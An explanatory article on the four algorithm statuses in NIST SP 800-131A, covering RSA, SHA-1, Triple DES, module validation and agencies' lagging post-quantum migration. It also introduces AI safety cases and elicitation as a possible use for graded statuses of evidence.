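# Graded algorithm statuses in NIST SP 800-131A, and whether AI safety evidence could use them

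## NIST's transition guidance and the background it assumes

In 2026 a United States federal agency may check a digital signature made with a 1024-bit RSA key, but it may not use such a key to create a new signature. RSA is a widely used public-key algorithm, and 1024 bits is the length of the key's modulus, a large number used in signing and checking. The rule comes from Special Publication (SP) 800-131A of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency in the US Department of Commerce that sets cryptographic standards for the civilian government. The edition now in force, *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2019), gives each algorithm an approval status that depends on its key length and intended use. The four statuses are acceptable, deprecated, disallowed and legacy use. Signing with the 1024-bit key is disallowed,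 and checking its signatures is legacy use. Legacy use does not cover RSA keys shorter than 1024 bits, which NIST never approved for signatures, and agencies must treat a signature from one as an unacceptable risk.

A plain list of valid and invalid algorithms could not include both of those answers, since the key is the same in both. Evidence about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) systems raises a similar difficulty, because as a result ages, it may still be good for some purposes but no longer for others.

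### The basic operations

Encryption turns readable data into ciphertext, which only the holder of the right key can turn back. In symmetric encryption, both sides hold the same secret key. The standard symmetric algorithm is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which works on 128-bit blocks and takes keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. A "mode of operation" specifies how to handle a message longer than one block. Public-key cryptography gives each party a pair of keys, one public and one private. Public-key methods are slow, so two computers typically use them only to establish a fresh secret key, then encrypt the traffic with a symmetric algorithm.

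A hash function takes input of any length and, without a key, returns a short output of fixed length, which is 256 bits for SHA-256. The output serves as a fingerprint of the input. Many uses require collision resistance, which means that it is infeasible to find two inputs with the same output (a collision). Collisions always exist because there are more possible inputs than outputs, so collision resistance depends on how much computation it takes to find one. A brute-force search takes about 2^(n/2) attempts for an n-bit output. SHA-256 therefore offers 128 bits of collision resistance, and the older SHA-1, with its 160-bit output, can offer at most 80.

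Digital signatures let anyone confirm who issued a message and that nobody has altered it since. The signer hashes the message and applies a private key to the hash. The recipient uses the matching public key to check the signature against the message's hash. In RSA, the public key is a number n, the product of two secret primes, together with an exponent e. The private key is an exponent d that reverses the effect of e. Signing a hash h gives s = h^d mod n (the remainder after division by n), and the verifier checks that s^e mod n equals h. With the toy values n = 61 × 53 = 3233, e = 17 and d = 2753, a hash of 65 gives the signature 588, and 588^17 mod 3233 is 65 again. Real schemes also pad the hash in a prescribed way before signing. Anyone who can factor n can work out d and forge signatures. Factoring 3233 is trivial, but factoring a 2048-bit n is far beyond today's computers. Since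 only the signer holds the private key, a signature can also serve as proof in a dispute that the signer signed the message.

A message authentication code (MAC) does part of the same job for parties who already share a secret key. The sender computes a short tag from the message and the key, and the recipient recomputes the tag and compares the two. HMAC, a common construction, computes the tag with a hash function, while CMAC uses a block cipher such as AES. Either holder of the key could have produced the tag, so a MAC cannot prove to an outsider which of them did.

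Barker and Roginsky describe encrypting, signing and computing a MAC as applying protection. Decrypting a file or verifying a signature or tag is processing already protected information. NIST can grade these two uses of an algorithm differently, as it does with the 1024-bit RSA key.

### Security strength

Cryptographers measure how hard an algorithm is to break in bits of security strength. Breaking an algorithm with n bits of strength takes about 2^n operations, so each extra bit doubles the work. A sound symmetric cipher has a strength close to its key length, since an attacker can do little better than try every key. RSA needs much longer keys for the same strength because factoring a number is far quicker than trying every possible divisor. Elliptic-curve signatures, a more compact kind of public-key signature, have a strength of about half their key length. The key lengths below for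 112 and 128 bits of strength come from the draft of the next edition of *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2024).

| Security strength | RSA key length | Elliptic-curve key length | Place in federal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | 1024 bits | 160 bits | Minimum for new protection before 2014 |
| 112 bits | 2048 bits | 224 bits | Current minimum |
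| 128 bits | 3072 bits | 256 bits | Planned minimum for block ciphers and hash functions from 2031 |

A machine that performed a billion billion operations a second would take two weeks to perform 2^80 operations and about 165 million years to perform 2^112.

These figures are estimates that hold only if the key came from a good source of randomness. They describe each component alone, but a signature is no stronger than the weaker of its key and its hash function, so a 3072-bit RSA key with a hash function of 112-bit collision resistance yields 112 bits. They count operations on ordinary computers only, so they don't show how well an algorithm would resist a quantum computer. Within the federal minimum, the data owner (the person or organisation responsible for the data) decides how much strength the data needs.

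### Authors, authority and editions

Elaine Barker and Allen Roginsky, of NIST's Computer Security Division, wrote SP 800-131A. NIST issues it under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, which makes the agency responsible for developing security standards and guidelines for federal information systems. It applies to federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive but unclassified information, and "shall" in its text marks a requirement on them. It does not apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for them expressly approve.

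Everyone else may follow it voluntarily. Companies that sell to the government have a practical reason to, because federal buyers look for cryptographic products validated under the FIPS 140 standard. Encryption Consulting, a security vendor, describes SP 800-131A as the document against which such products are measured.

SP 800-131A specifies no algorithms of its own. NIST specifies many of them in Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS), which the Secretary of Commerce can make mandatory for agencies: FIPS 186 covers signatures, FIPS 197 covers AES, FIPS 180 and 202 cover hash functions, and FIPS 198 covers HMAC. Others, such as CMAC, are specified in other Special Publications. SP 800-57 Part 1 gives general advice on managing keys, from creation to destruction, and contains the strength estimates that SP 800-131A uses. An agency that wants to sign a document can find the method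 in FIPS 186, the strength of its key in SP 800-57, and whether and until when it may use that method in SP 800-131A.

SP 800-57 Part 1 and SP 800-131A have both carried time frames for algorithms. A draft revision of SP 800-57 Part 1 (Barker and Barker, 2025) removes the time frames for approval status and refers readers to SP 800-131A for them. If NIST adopts that change, those dates will appear only in SP 800-131A.

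NIST published the first edition of SP 800-131A in January 2011. *Transitions* (Barker and Roginsky, 2015) replaced it in November 2015, and Revision 2 followed on 21 March 2019. NIST released a draft of Revision 3 on 21 October 2024 and accepted comments until 4 December. NIST's *Key Management Guidelines* web page, last updated in December 2025, lists the final version as under internal review, and Encryption Consulting still listed Revision 2 as the current final edition in August 2026. Revision 3 is therefore best read as a statement of what NIST intends, and agencies should use Revision 2 to determine what they may do today.

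### Why algorithms age

The mathematics of an algorithm never changes, but the cost of breaking it falls.

An algorithm's security strength sometimes falls because somebody finds a better attack, and SHA-1 is the standard example. Finding a collision should have taken about 2^80 computations, but cryptanalysts brought the figure well below that from 2005 onwards, and in 2017 researchers at CWI Amsterdam and Google produced a collision. In Revision 2, Barker and Roginsky bar SHA-1 from new signatures, apart from exceptions that NIST makes for particular protocols, but leave it acceptable for uses that do not depend on collision resistance. Since such an attack damages one property of an algorithm, giving each use its own status lets NIST withdraw only the uses that depend on that property.

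New attacks can also turn out to matter little. On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published papers with findings from an internal research model, including a theoretical quantum attack on the kind of mathematical problem behind two of NIST's newest standards. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers found that, at the sizes in those standards, the attack would take far more computing power than the best attacks already known, which are themselves impractical. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it was still confident in the standards, but called on cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections because AI was providing ever more capable analytic tools. US security agencies had gone a little further the day before, saying in a joint statement quoted in Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026) that discoveries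 by AI companies affected some cryptography in current use, though they did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat".

Cheaper computing is easier to plan for, and it is the main reason the federal minimum rose from 80 to 112 bits. The chosen strength must be sufficient for as long as the data needs protection. Barker and Roginsky give the example in Revision 2 of data that must stay secure for 15 years. Even in 2019, 112 bits would not suffice for such data, because the 15 years run past 2030, when SP 800-57 calls for 128 bits. NIST (2026) has already announced, in a bulletin of 19 November 2026, that it will raise the minimum to 128 bits in its guidelines for TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic.

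A sufficiently large quantum computer could factor numbers efficiently with a method that Peter Shor published in 1994, and a variant of the method defeats elliptic curves. Longer keys would not help much, since the attack scales well with key length. NIST's final road map of October 2026, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* by Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026), therefore deprecates RSA at every approved key size after 2030, as Ivezic (2026) points out in *NIST IR 8547 Final*. AES is much less vulnerable, and in the 2024 draft Barker and Roginsky expect all three of its key lengths to remain secure for the foreseeable future.

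Nobody has yet built a quantum computer that can break RSA at the key lengths in use. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* gives two reasons why NIST is acting early. Adversaries can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once such a computer exists, and past algorithm changes have taken 10 to 20 years from the new standard to full use. Waiting for a successful attack before changing an algorithm's status would be too late to protect the recorded data.

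### Safety cases, safety evidence and elicitation

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers wrote safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms long before AI developers adopted them. The author starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence a reviewer can inspect.

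Suppose a developer wants to release a chatbot and must show that it would not give a layperson serious help with making a biological weapon. The developer might claim that the underlying model lacks the necessary knowledge, and cite a test in which it answered laboratory questions badly. That test result is safety evidence, a term that covers the tests, studies and analyses used to support a claim about an AI system's safety. The standing of a piece of evidence is what people may currently rely on it for. The same test result might have standing for a limited trial with a few hundred users but not for a public release.

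A model may score badly on such a test because it cannot do the task or because the testers failed to get it to. Elicitation is the effort to rule out the second explanation by bringing out the most the model can do. Testers rewrite their prompts, let the model try many times, give it tools such as a web browser, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the task. Failure on a single plain prompt supports a far weaker claim than failure after weeks of fine-tuning.

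Elicitation also keeps improving after a test ends. A model that failed in January may pass in June because someone has found a better way to prompt it or connected it to a new tool, even though the model itself has not changed. Something similar happened to SHA-1, where the attacks improved while the function stayed the same. But cryptographers can quantify the work that the best known attack requires, whereas evaluators can list the hours, prompts and tools that went into a test but have no agreed unit for converting that list into a margin of safety. Developers may also update the model behind a product without changing its name, so an old result may describe a system that is no longer in use.

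## The four statuses: acceptable, deprecated, disallowed and legacy use

SP 800-131A defines the four approval statuses near the start, and every table in the document relies on these definitions. Barker and Roginsky reworded them in the 2024 draft of Revision 3. The table below compares the draft's definitions with those in Revision 2.

| Status | Revision 2 (2019, in force) | Revision 3 (2024 draft) |
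|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | The algorithm and key length are "safe to use", with no known security risk if users follow the associated guidance | The algorithm and key length or strength are "approved for use" under the associated guidance |
| Deprecated | Agencies may apply protection with it, but the user must accept some security risk | Agencies may use it, but there is some security risk, which the data owner must examine before deciding |
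| Disallowed | No longer allowed for applying protection | No longer allowed for the stated purpose |
| Legacy use | Allowed only for processing information that is already protected | The same, but applications should by default treat the data as no better assured than unprotected data |

### Changes in the definitions

In Revision 2, "acceptable" means that the algorithm is safe and that nobody currently knows of a risk in using it as directed. The draft defines the term only as permission to use the algorithm, without mentioning safety or risk.

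The older claim was hard to reconcile with the rest of Revision 2. Barker and Roginsky warned there that large quantum computers would threaten NIST's public-key algorithms, yet they graded signing with a 2048-bit RSA key as acceptable, without an end date. That grade could be defended on the grounds that no such computer existed, so the risk was not yet current. The defense is weaker for the draft, which keeps the same key acceptable through 2030 although NIST had already published standards to replace RSA. The new definition avoids the problem but is less informative, because an acceptable algorithm may now have a known weakness that NIST considers tolerable for now.

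In the first edition, from 2011, Barker and Roginsky used "approved" for any algorithm that NIST had specified in a FIPS or a Special Publication, and "acceptable" for the separate judgement that the algorithm was safe. The draft's glossary still defines "approved" in roughly this way. FF3, a way of encrypting data without changing its format, meets that definition because SP 800-38G specifies it, yet FF3 is disallowed in the draft. "Approved for use" in the definition of acceptable must therefore mean something more than "approved" in the glossary. Encryption Consulting lists both "approved" and "restricted" among the statuses in SP 800-131A, but neither is a status in Revision 2, where Barker and Roginsky dropped "restricted", a form of deprecated with extra limits.

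The first edition used "disallowed" in its tables without defining it. Revision 2 defines the term only for applying new protection, but some of its entries do not fit that definition. One concerns RSA key transport, in which one party chooses a secret key and sends it encrypted with the other party's public key. Revision 2 disallows key transport with RSA keys shorter than 2048 bits, and Barker and Roginsky note that the document covers decrypting a transported key as well as encrypting one. Read literally, this bars an agency from recovering the AES key for an old message if the sender encrypted that key with a 1024-bit RSA key, even though decryption applies no protection.

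Two changes in the draft remove the conflict. "Disallowed" now means no longer allowed for the stated purpose, which can include processing, and decrypting a key sent under 1024-bit RSA becomes legacy use. However, the draft's glossary still has the narrow definition, under which a disallowed status never rules out checking or decrypting. The draft's list of changes includes the longer treatment of legacy use but not the new wording of "acceptable" or "disallowed", so the glossary entry looks like an oversight that NIST could correct in the final version.

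### Separate statuses for applying and processing

Revision 2 has no general rule that connects the status for applying protection with the status for processing protected information. The draft has one. For applying protection, the possible statuses are acceptable, deprecated and disallowed. For processing protected information, they are acceptable and legacy use. If applying is acceptable or deprecated, processing is acceptable. If applying is disallowed, processing is legacy use. These entries come from the draft:

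| Algorithm and use | Applying protection | Processing protected information |
|---|---|---|
| RSA signatures, 1024-bit key | Disallowed | Legacy use |
| RSA signatures, 2048-bit key | Acceptable through 2030, then deprecated | Acceptable |
| SHA-1 in signatures | Disallowed | Legacy use |
| SHA-1 in other uses | Deprecated through 2030, then disallowed | Acceptable through 2030, then legacy use |
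| Triple DES encryption | Disallowed | Legacy use |

Under the rule, the status for applying protection determines the status for processing, so only three of the six possible combinations are permitted. For example, if an agency computes an authentication tag with HMAC and SHA-1 in December 2030, using a sufficiently long key, creating the tag is deprecated and checking it is acceptable. On 1 January 2031, creating another such tag becomes disallowed, and checking the December one becomes legacy use.

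Under this pairing, whoever creates the protected data decides whether to use a deprecated algorithm. That seems sensible, because a signer can choose a stronger algorithm, while a recipient has to check whatever signature arrives.

Some of these entries are stricter than Revision 2, which sets no end date for signing with 2048-bit RSA keys or for the uses of SHA-1 it still accepts.

### Exceptions to the pairing

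Triple DES, an older cipher that AES has largely replaced, did not follow this pattern while NIST was phasing it out. From March 2019 through 2023, Revision 2 classified encryption with the stronger, three-key version as deprecated and decryption as legacy use. The draft's rule would have made decryption acceptable for those years.

This was deliberate, since Barker and Roginsky had treated 1024-bit RSA keys the same way in 2011. Signing with one was deprecated from 2011 through 2013, while checking the signatures became legacy use at the start of 2011. The pairing in the draft is therefore new, and it comes with a harsher meaning of legacy use. Under the old combination, an agency could encrypt a file with Triple DES one day in 2022 and decrypt it the next under legacy use. That did little harm when legacy use meant only that there was some risk. But if applications had to treat the decrypted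 file as if it had never been protected, as the draft recommends, permitting the encryption would make little sense.

In the draft, KMAC, a MAC algorithm that NIST derived from SHA-3 and published in 2016, is an exception to the pairing rule. Computing a KMAC tag with a key of less than 112 bits is disallowed, so under the rule checking one should be legacy use. The draft disallows checking as well, as Revision 2 already did. Barker and Roginsky explain in a footnote that NIST approved KMAC only after it had made 112 bits the minimum, so no agency could have legitimately produced a tag with a shorter key. HMAC is older than that minimum, so agencies may hold legitimate tags made with shorter keys, and checking those is legacy use.

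Legacy use thus depends on an algorithm's history as well as its strength, because the protection must have been within the rules when someone created it. The elliptic-curve signature scheme EdDSA, for example, has no legacy-use entry because NIST never approved it below 128 bits of strength. Barker and Roginsky don't include this condition in the pairing rule, so a reader has to gather it from the footnote and the details under the tables.

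Key derivation fits the rule poorly for a different reason. A key-derivation function turns a password or shared secret into a working key, and the computation is the same whether that key will encrypt an archive or decrypt one. The draft's tables list a single status for both uses. With SHA-1, that status is deprecated through 2030 and legacy use after that, and "disallowed" never appears. If someone uses a SHA-1 function in 2031 to derive a key from a password and decrypt an archive from 2029, that is legacy use. If the key encrypts a new archive, the pairing rule implies that the derivation is disallowed, but the reader has to work this out.

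### Mode, data and purpose

AES is acceptable at all three key lengths in both editions, but an agency needs to know more than that before it uses AES for a particular job. Revision 2 accepts AES in any approved mode from the SP 800-38 series, including electronic codebook (ECB) mode, which encrypts each 128-bit block separately with the same key. Identical blocks of text therefore produce identical blocks of ciphertext, and patterns in the data can remain visible.

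In the draft, the status of ECB depends on what it is used for, even when the cipher and key are the same. Encrypting secret data with it is disallowed. Decrypting data encrypted before Revision 3 was published is legacy use. ECB remains acceptable where confidentiality is not the aim, for example in challenge-response protocols, in which one computer proves to another that it holds a key. It also remains acceptable for generating initialization vectors, the starting values that some other modes need.

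An algorithm's status can also depend on the data it encrypts. FF1 is a mode for format-preserving encryption, which can turn a nine-digit number into another nine-digit number that fits the same database field. In the draft, FF1 is acceptable only if the domain, the set of possible inputs, has at least one million members. A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, so an agency could use FF1 for it. A five-digit postal code has only 100,000, so using FF1 for it is disallowed, even with the same key and for the same purpose.

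The draft also leaves unclear whether the pairing rule applies to FF1 with small domains and to FF3. It has a separate entry for decryption with ECB, but for these two it has only the word "disallowed" in a table that covers both encryption and decryption. The explanation for KMAC does not apply here, since NIST specified FF1 and FF3 in 2016 and agencies may well hold data that they encrypted with them. Either the pairing rule applies and decryption is legacy use, or decryption is disallowed too, as the table's stated purpose implies, and an agency may not read its own old records. The first reading is more plausible, because an attacker who can break the encryption gains nothing from the agency's own decryption. Barker and Roginsky similarly argue that restricting decryption is not an effective way to manage the risk. The final text still needs to state which reading is correct.

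An algorithm's status can also depend on its implementation. The draft treats AES in Galois/Counter Mode (GCM), which both encrypts and authenticates data, as acceptable only if the software follows one of the scenarios in NIST's FIPS 140 implementation guidance. A usable entry therefore has to name the algorithm, key length, mode and purpose, and in a few cases a property of the data or the software.

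### Similar terms elsewhere

In software, a deprecated function still works, but its maintainers advise against using it, usually because they have a replacement and may later remove the old one. People may also still use an algorithm that NIST has deprecated, but NIST's definition includes a security risk, and removal does not have to follow. In the draft, signing with a 2048-bit RSA key becomes deprecated after 2030, with no date for disallowing it. Barker and Roginsky also deprecate some ways of encrypting one key with another, those that combine a separate encryption mode and authentication method. This lasts until NIST provides guidance on doing it securely, so those methods might become acceptable again.

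An algorithm can also become disallowed without first being deprecated. In the draft, creating HMAC tags with keys of at least 112 but less than 128 bits goes from acceptable to disallowed at the end of 2030, even with a strong hash function.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's protocol standards, grades requirements with capitalised words. MUST NOT forbids something, much as disallowed does. SHOULD NOT is the closest match for deprecated. It advises against something but allows it if the implementer has a good reason and understands the consequences. Both are instructions about how to build or use a protocol, and they have no dates of their own. Neither is equivalent to legacy use, but a standard can reach a similar result by giving separate instructions for creating and checking signatures.

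European certifiers use terms that are easy to confuse with NIST's. The European Cybersecurity Certification Group's *Agreed Cryptographic Mechanisms* (2025) lists the cryptography that national certification authorities should be ready to accept in products, and classifies each mechanism as recommended or legacy. A recommended mechanism offers at least 125 bits of security and reflects the state of the art. A legacy mechanism is in wide use and offers at least 100 bits, but developers should phase it out as soon as practical.

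Each legacy mechanism has a validity period. The notation L[2031] means acceptance ends on 31 December 2031. L[2031+], the default, means acceptance will last at least until 2031 and the group may extend it. SP 800-131A has no counterpart to the plus sign, so an algorithm that is acceptable without a date has no minimum period of acceptance.

NIST's "legacy use" status never permits anyone to create new protected data, but a European "legacy" mechanism may still protect new data, even in a newly designed system, if the developer can justify it by the need for backward compatibility. The NIST status nearest to European "legacy" is deprecated, and the nearest single case is Triple DES in Revision 2, which existing applications could keep using for encryption until the end of 2023 but new applications could not. The European Cybersecurity Certification Group also defines its categories for a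 mechanism as a whole, without NIST's distinction between creating signatures and verifying them.

The same key can have a different status on the European and American scales because the two bodies set different safety margins. A 2048-bit RSA key has 112 bits of security, which is below the European threshold for "recommended". Portail Qualité's *New version of the SOG-IS Agreed Cryptographic Mechanisms published*, a Luxembourg government notice about an earlier European list, gives 31 December 2025 as the last day for RSA keys of at least 1900 but less than 3000 bits. The 2025 list keeps that date. In 2026, a US federal agency may still sign new documents with a 2048-bit RSA key, but the same key is past its deadline for European product certification.

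The European wording may soon change. Version 2 of the list still applied in August 2026, according to the files published with the *EUCC Guidelines on Cryptography* (2024) by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. EUCC is the EU's certification scheme for IT products. A draft of version 3 was open for public review until the end of July 2026. PQShield's *ENISA publishes draft of Agreed Cryptographic Mechanisms version 3* reports that the draft replaces "legacy" with "admissible", with dates such as A[2033] and A[2033+], and requires developers to formally justify using an admissible mechanism. The European term would then no longer clash with NIST's "legacy use".

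NIST left DSA, an older signature algorithm, out of the 2023 edition of FIPS 186. The draft of Revision 3 disallows signing with DSA at every key length and classifies checking old DSA signatures as legacy use. PQShield, which sells post-quantum cryptography, also writes that NIST has deprecated DSA, which understates the change.

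## Deprecated algorithms: permitted use at the data owner's risk

When NIST deprecates an algorithm, it leaves each organisation to judge whether the algorithm is good enough for its own data.

### Accepting the risk

In Revision 2, Barker and Roginsky make the user, or the user's organisation, responsible for deciding how much risk an application and its data can tolerate and for choosing any measures to reduce it. If the user finds the risk unacceptable, the algorithm is disallowed for that user, whatever its status in the tables. Archer (2024), writing for SafeLogic, a seller of validated cryptographic software, explains in *NIST Releases Draft of SP 800-131A Rev3 for Upcoming Algorithm Transitions* that the 2024 draft gives this job to the data owner, who judges each application separately. The change matters when a contractor runs the system, because the contractor is the user but the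 agency and the people in its records bear the loss if the encryption fails.

An agency that owns the data may be stricter and treat a deprecated algorithm as disallowed, but it can't make a disallowed algorithm usable by accepting the risk.

The risk of using a deprecated algorithm can depend on the application, as it did with SHA-1 signatures. From 2011 through 2013, agencies could still sign with SHA-1 at their own risk. An attacker might prepare two messages with the same hash, get the harmless one signed, and then claim that the signature belonged to the other. In the 2011 edition, Barker and Roginsky asked users to weigh this risk for each application and to avoid SHA-1 as far as possible when signing public-key certificates, which tie a public key to its owner. A forged certificate would let an attacker pose as someone else to everyone who relied on the issuer. An office that signs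 only minutes it has written itself runs a much smaller risk, because the attack works only if the attacker can influence what gets signed.

Barker and Roginsky have also stated since 2011 that the risk of using a deprecated algorithm "increases over time". Attacks get easier while the status stays the same, so a risk that was tolerable in the first year may not be in the third. They warned signers with 1024-bit RSA keys that the danger would be greatest near the end of 2013, and especially serious for signatures that had to remain valid after that.

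For encryption, the risk can outlast the deprecated status, since adversaries can store ciphertext until they are able to decrypt it. Suppose an agency used Triple DES in 2022 to encrypt a personnel file that must stay secret until 2040, then sent it over a public network. The agency accepted a risk lasting 18 years, although the deprecated status lasted less than two more years.

Revision 2 gives no method for measuring the risk, sets no interval for reassessing it and does not require the assessment to be documented. An organisation that never noticed it was using a deprecated algorithm therefore complies until the transition date, just as one that examined the algorithm carefully does. This is a serious gap, because the deprecated status depends on the data owner's judgement.

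### Limits on deprecated algorithms

NIST can also limit how people use a deprecated algorithm, and its limits on Triple DES are the clearest example. Triple DES applies the older DES cipher three times, using a set of keys called a key bundle. The three-key version uses a different key each time, while the weaker two-key version uses the same key for the first and third steps.

One limit kept three-key Triple DES encryption out of new applications from March 2019 through 2023. Barker and Roginsky put the same limit on CMAC tags computed with three-key Triple DES, but did not repeat it in their entry on key wrapping (encrypting one key with another). Under this limit, the number of systems needing replacement would at least stop growing.

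SP 800-67, the Triple DES specification, also limits encryption under one key bundle to 2^20 (about a million) 64-bit blocks, or roughly 8 megabytes of data.

The reason is the short block. In the usual modes of operation, two identical ciphertext blocks under the same keys reveal information about the plaintext. With 64-bit blocks, a match becomes likely after about 2^32 blocks, or 34 gigabytes, which a busy connection can reach. After 2^20 blocks, about 2^39 pairs could match, each with a chance of 1 in 2^64, so the chance of any match is about 1 in 2^25, or 1 in 34 million.

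Cryptomathic, a vendor of cryptographic software, says in its post *3DES is Officially Being Retired* that NIST acted after researchers demonstrated attacks on Triple DES in real protocols. It says the 8-megabyte cap made the cipher impractical for TLS and for IPsec, which encrypts traffic between networks. A system could still comply by changing keys every 8 megabytes, but for heavy traffic the cap was close to a ban. Payment systems could meet it much more easily because their messages are short, and Cryptomathic describes Triple DES as still widely used there.

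### The restricted status, 2011 to 2015

Until 2015, NIST had a separate status, "restricted", for deprecated algorithms with limits of this kind. Only two-key Triple DES ever held it, from 2011 through 2015, and only for encrypting data and wrapping keys. The limit was again 2^20 blocks per key, and it covered keys that agencies had started using before 2011.

The 2^20-block limit is the same as the later cap for three-key Triple DES, but the reason is different. The best known attack on two-key Triple DES needs plaintext blocks matched with their ciphertext, and it takes less work as the attacker collects more of them. In the 2011 edition, Barker and Roginsky give the security strength as 120 − n bits when the attacker has 2^n matched blocks. NIST's usual rating of 80 bits assumes 2^40 matched blocks. Limiting each key to 2^20 blocks also limits the attacker to 2^20 matched blocks, which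 gives a strength of 100 bits.

The cap therefore made the attack about a million times harder without changing the algorithm. The permission was temporary because a strength of 100 bits was still below the new minimum of 112. Computing CMAC tags with two-key Triple DES was deprecated without the cap, probably because a tag does not give an attacker matched blocks of plaintext and ciphertext, as encrypted text can.

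The status disappeared because no algorithms were left to assign to it. A July 2015 draft by Barker and Roginsky still contained the definition. *SP 800-131A Transitions and Related Implementation Guidance*, a set of slides from November 2015 by Roginsky and Vassilev, describes the category as due to disappear after that year, when two-key encryption became disallowed. Revision 2, from 2019, no longer includes it, and the change history records the removal without giving a reason.

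NIST lost little by dropping the word, since Barker and Roginsky could still attach limits to a deprecated algorithm, as they did for three-key Triple DES. But someone who looks up three-key encryption in the Revision 2 table finds only "deprecated through 2023", and has to read the text below it to learn about the cap and the bar on new applications.

Limits are also hard to enforce. Thales' *NIST SP 800-131A*, a page in the manual for a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and performs cryptographic operations), says that the firmware does not apply the two-key cap, for practical and performance reasons. Customers who wanted to comply had to count the blocks in their own applications. But the device did block two-key Triple DES encryption once it was disallowed. According to Thales' *NIST SP 800-131A Changes*, the block took effect on 1 January 2016 in FIPS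 mode, the setting that restricts the device to what the federal standard permits. Blocking an operation takes a simple check, whereas a cap requires a running count for every key, including any copies on other devices.

### How a status reaches products

Most people who use encryption buy a product and never choose an algorithm. NIST's statuses affect them through the validation of cryptographic modules, the hardware or software components that carry out the cryptography. Independent accredited laboratories do the testing. NIST then validates the individual algorithms under one programme and, together with its Canadian counterpart, the whole module under another. NIST's *Annex A* (2017), the list of approved functions for FIPS 140-2, places the transition guidance, SP 800-131A, first.

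In February 2011, Barker and Roginsky, with Randall Easter and Sharon Keller, circulated a companion draft, SP 800-131B, that explained how each status would affect validation. The table gives the main rules.

| Status | New submissions | Existing validations |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Open, until the end date if there is one | Remain valid |
| Deprecated | Open until the end date | Remain valid until the end date |
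| Restricted | Open until the end date, but the vendor must state the cap in the module's published security policy | Subject to review at the end date |
| Legacy use | Open, for processing only | Remain valid |
| Disallowed | Closed | NIST revokes them or marks the disallowed parts |

For vendors, there was little difference between acceptable and deprecated algorithms. A company could submit a new product with a deprecated algorithm until the last day of the deprecation period. The main exception was a group of old random number generators, for which NIST planned to stop accepting new submissions earlier. Otherwise, the vendor only had to mention the deprecated status in the product's security policy, which buyers might not read.

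The draft also shows that a module's certificate may not reflect a change of status. If NIST disallowed only one of an algorithm's key lengths, the algorithm's own record would carry a note, but the module certificate that referred to it would not change. Many older certificates lacked the detail needed to tell whether a module still complied. Barker and Roginsky therefore left users to check that the algorithms and key sizes in their systems met SP 800-131A.

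NIST retired the draft of SP 800-131B on 23 April 2012 without finalizing it, and moved its contents to entry W.14 of the FIPS 140-2 Implementation Guidance, a collection of rulings for laboratories and vendors that NIST amends as questions arise. The module programme now keeps a historical list of certificates that have expired or that rely on algorithms NIST no longer permits. Agencies should not buy a listed module for new systems, but they may keep using one they already have after assessing the risk themselves. NIST treated three-key Triple DES similarly from 2019 to 2023, but the historical list applies to whole products.

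A single status change can remove many algorithms from a product. NIST deprecated the old random number generators from 2011 and disallowed them from the end of 2015. Roginsky and Vassilev stressed that the ban was retroactive, so it covered modules that NIST had already validated. Modules use random numbers to make keys and other secret or unpredictable values, so the ban affected every algorithm that relied on one of the old generators, even if the algorithm itself was sound.

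FIPS 140-3, the current standard for validating modules, has only two labels for algorithms. Archer explains that "approved" covers acceptable algorithms, as well as deprecated and legacy-use ones used according to the rules, while "non-approved" covers disallowed algorithms and uses that break the rules. A buyer who sees "approved" on a certificate cannot tell from that word whether NIST has warned against the algorithm. Much of the information in the four statuses therefore does not reach the people who are supposed to accept the risk.

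### Does deprecation change behaviour?

Critics can argue that a permitted but discouraged status encourages delay, because replacing an algorithm costs money now, the harm from keeping it is uncertain and would come later, and waiting breaks no rule.

The dates NIST set for RSA key transport give this argument some support. At the end of 2013, NIST deprecated methods that did not follow its specification, and in 2015 it planned to disallow them after 2017. But Revision 2 (Barker and Roginsky, March 2019) listed them as deprecated through 2020, and one common padding method, PKCS #1 version 1.5, as deprecated through 2023. An organisation that had ignored the 2017 date got at least three more years, and a vendor might reasonably have concluded that the next date could move too.

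Better evidence would be a yearly count of systems that still used an algorithm while it was deprecated. For federal agencies, the nearest thing is *Quantum Computing* (October 2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates the government for Congress. GAO checked whether each of 24 large agencies had listed its systems with cryptography that quantum computers could break, estimated the cost of replacing that cryptography and tested the replacements. No agency had fully done all three.

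According to MeriTalk's *GAO*, a news report on the audit, only one agency had a complete inventory of its priority systems, and none had tested the new algorithms in its own environment. Eighteen agencies reported lacking the necessary expertise, and 23 had no documented process for keeping an inventory up to date. Officials at 15 agencies told GAO it was too early to use automated tools for finding vulnerable cryptography, or that they were waiting for another agency to recommend some.

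The audit is weaker evidence about deprecation than it may seem. FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* reports that it covered February 2024 to September 2025. Signing with a 2048-bit RSA key was acceptable under Revision 2 throughout that time, so the agencies were not neglecting an algorithm that NIST had told them to examine. However, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, had told them to prepare inventories and cost estimates, and they fell short on those as well. Delay is therefore not limited to algorithms that an agency may lawfully keep. Lack of staff, money and information would also slow the response to a ban.

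A data owner can't make an informed decision to accept an algorithm's risk without knowing that its systems use the algorithm. Biometric Update's *GAO finds US agencies unprepared for quantum threats to digital identity* notes that some agencies had inaccurate information about which algorithms their systems used. Experts on a panel described in FedTech's *Agencies Question Security Protocols Amid Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) said that many agencies could not confidently name the cryptography that protects their systems today. In such an agency, the deprecated status amounts to permission, because the owner has accepted the risk only formally, if at all.

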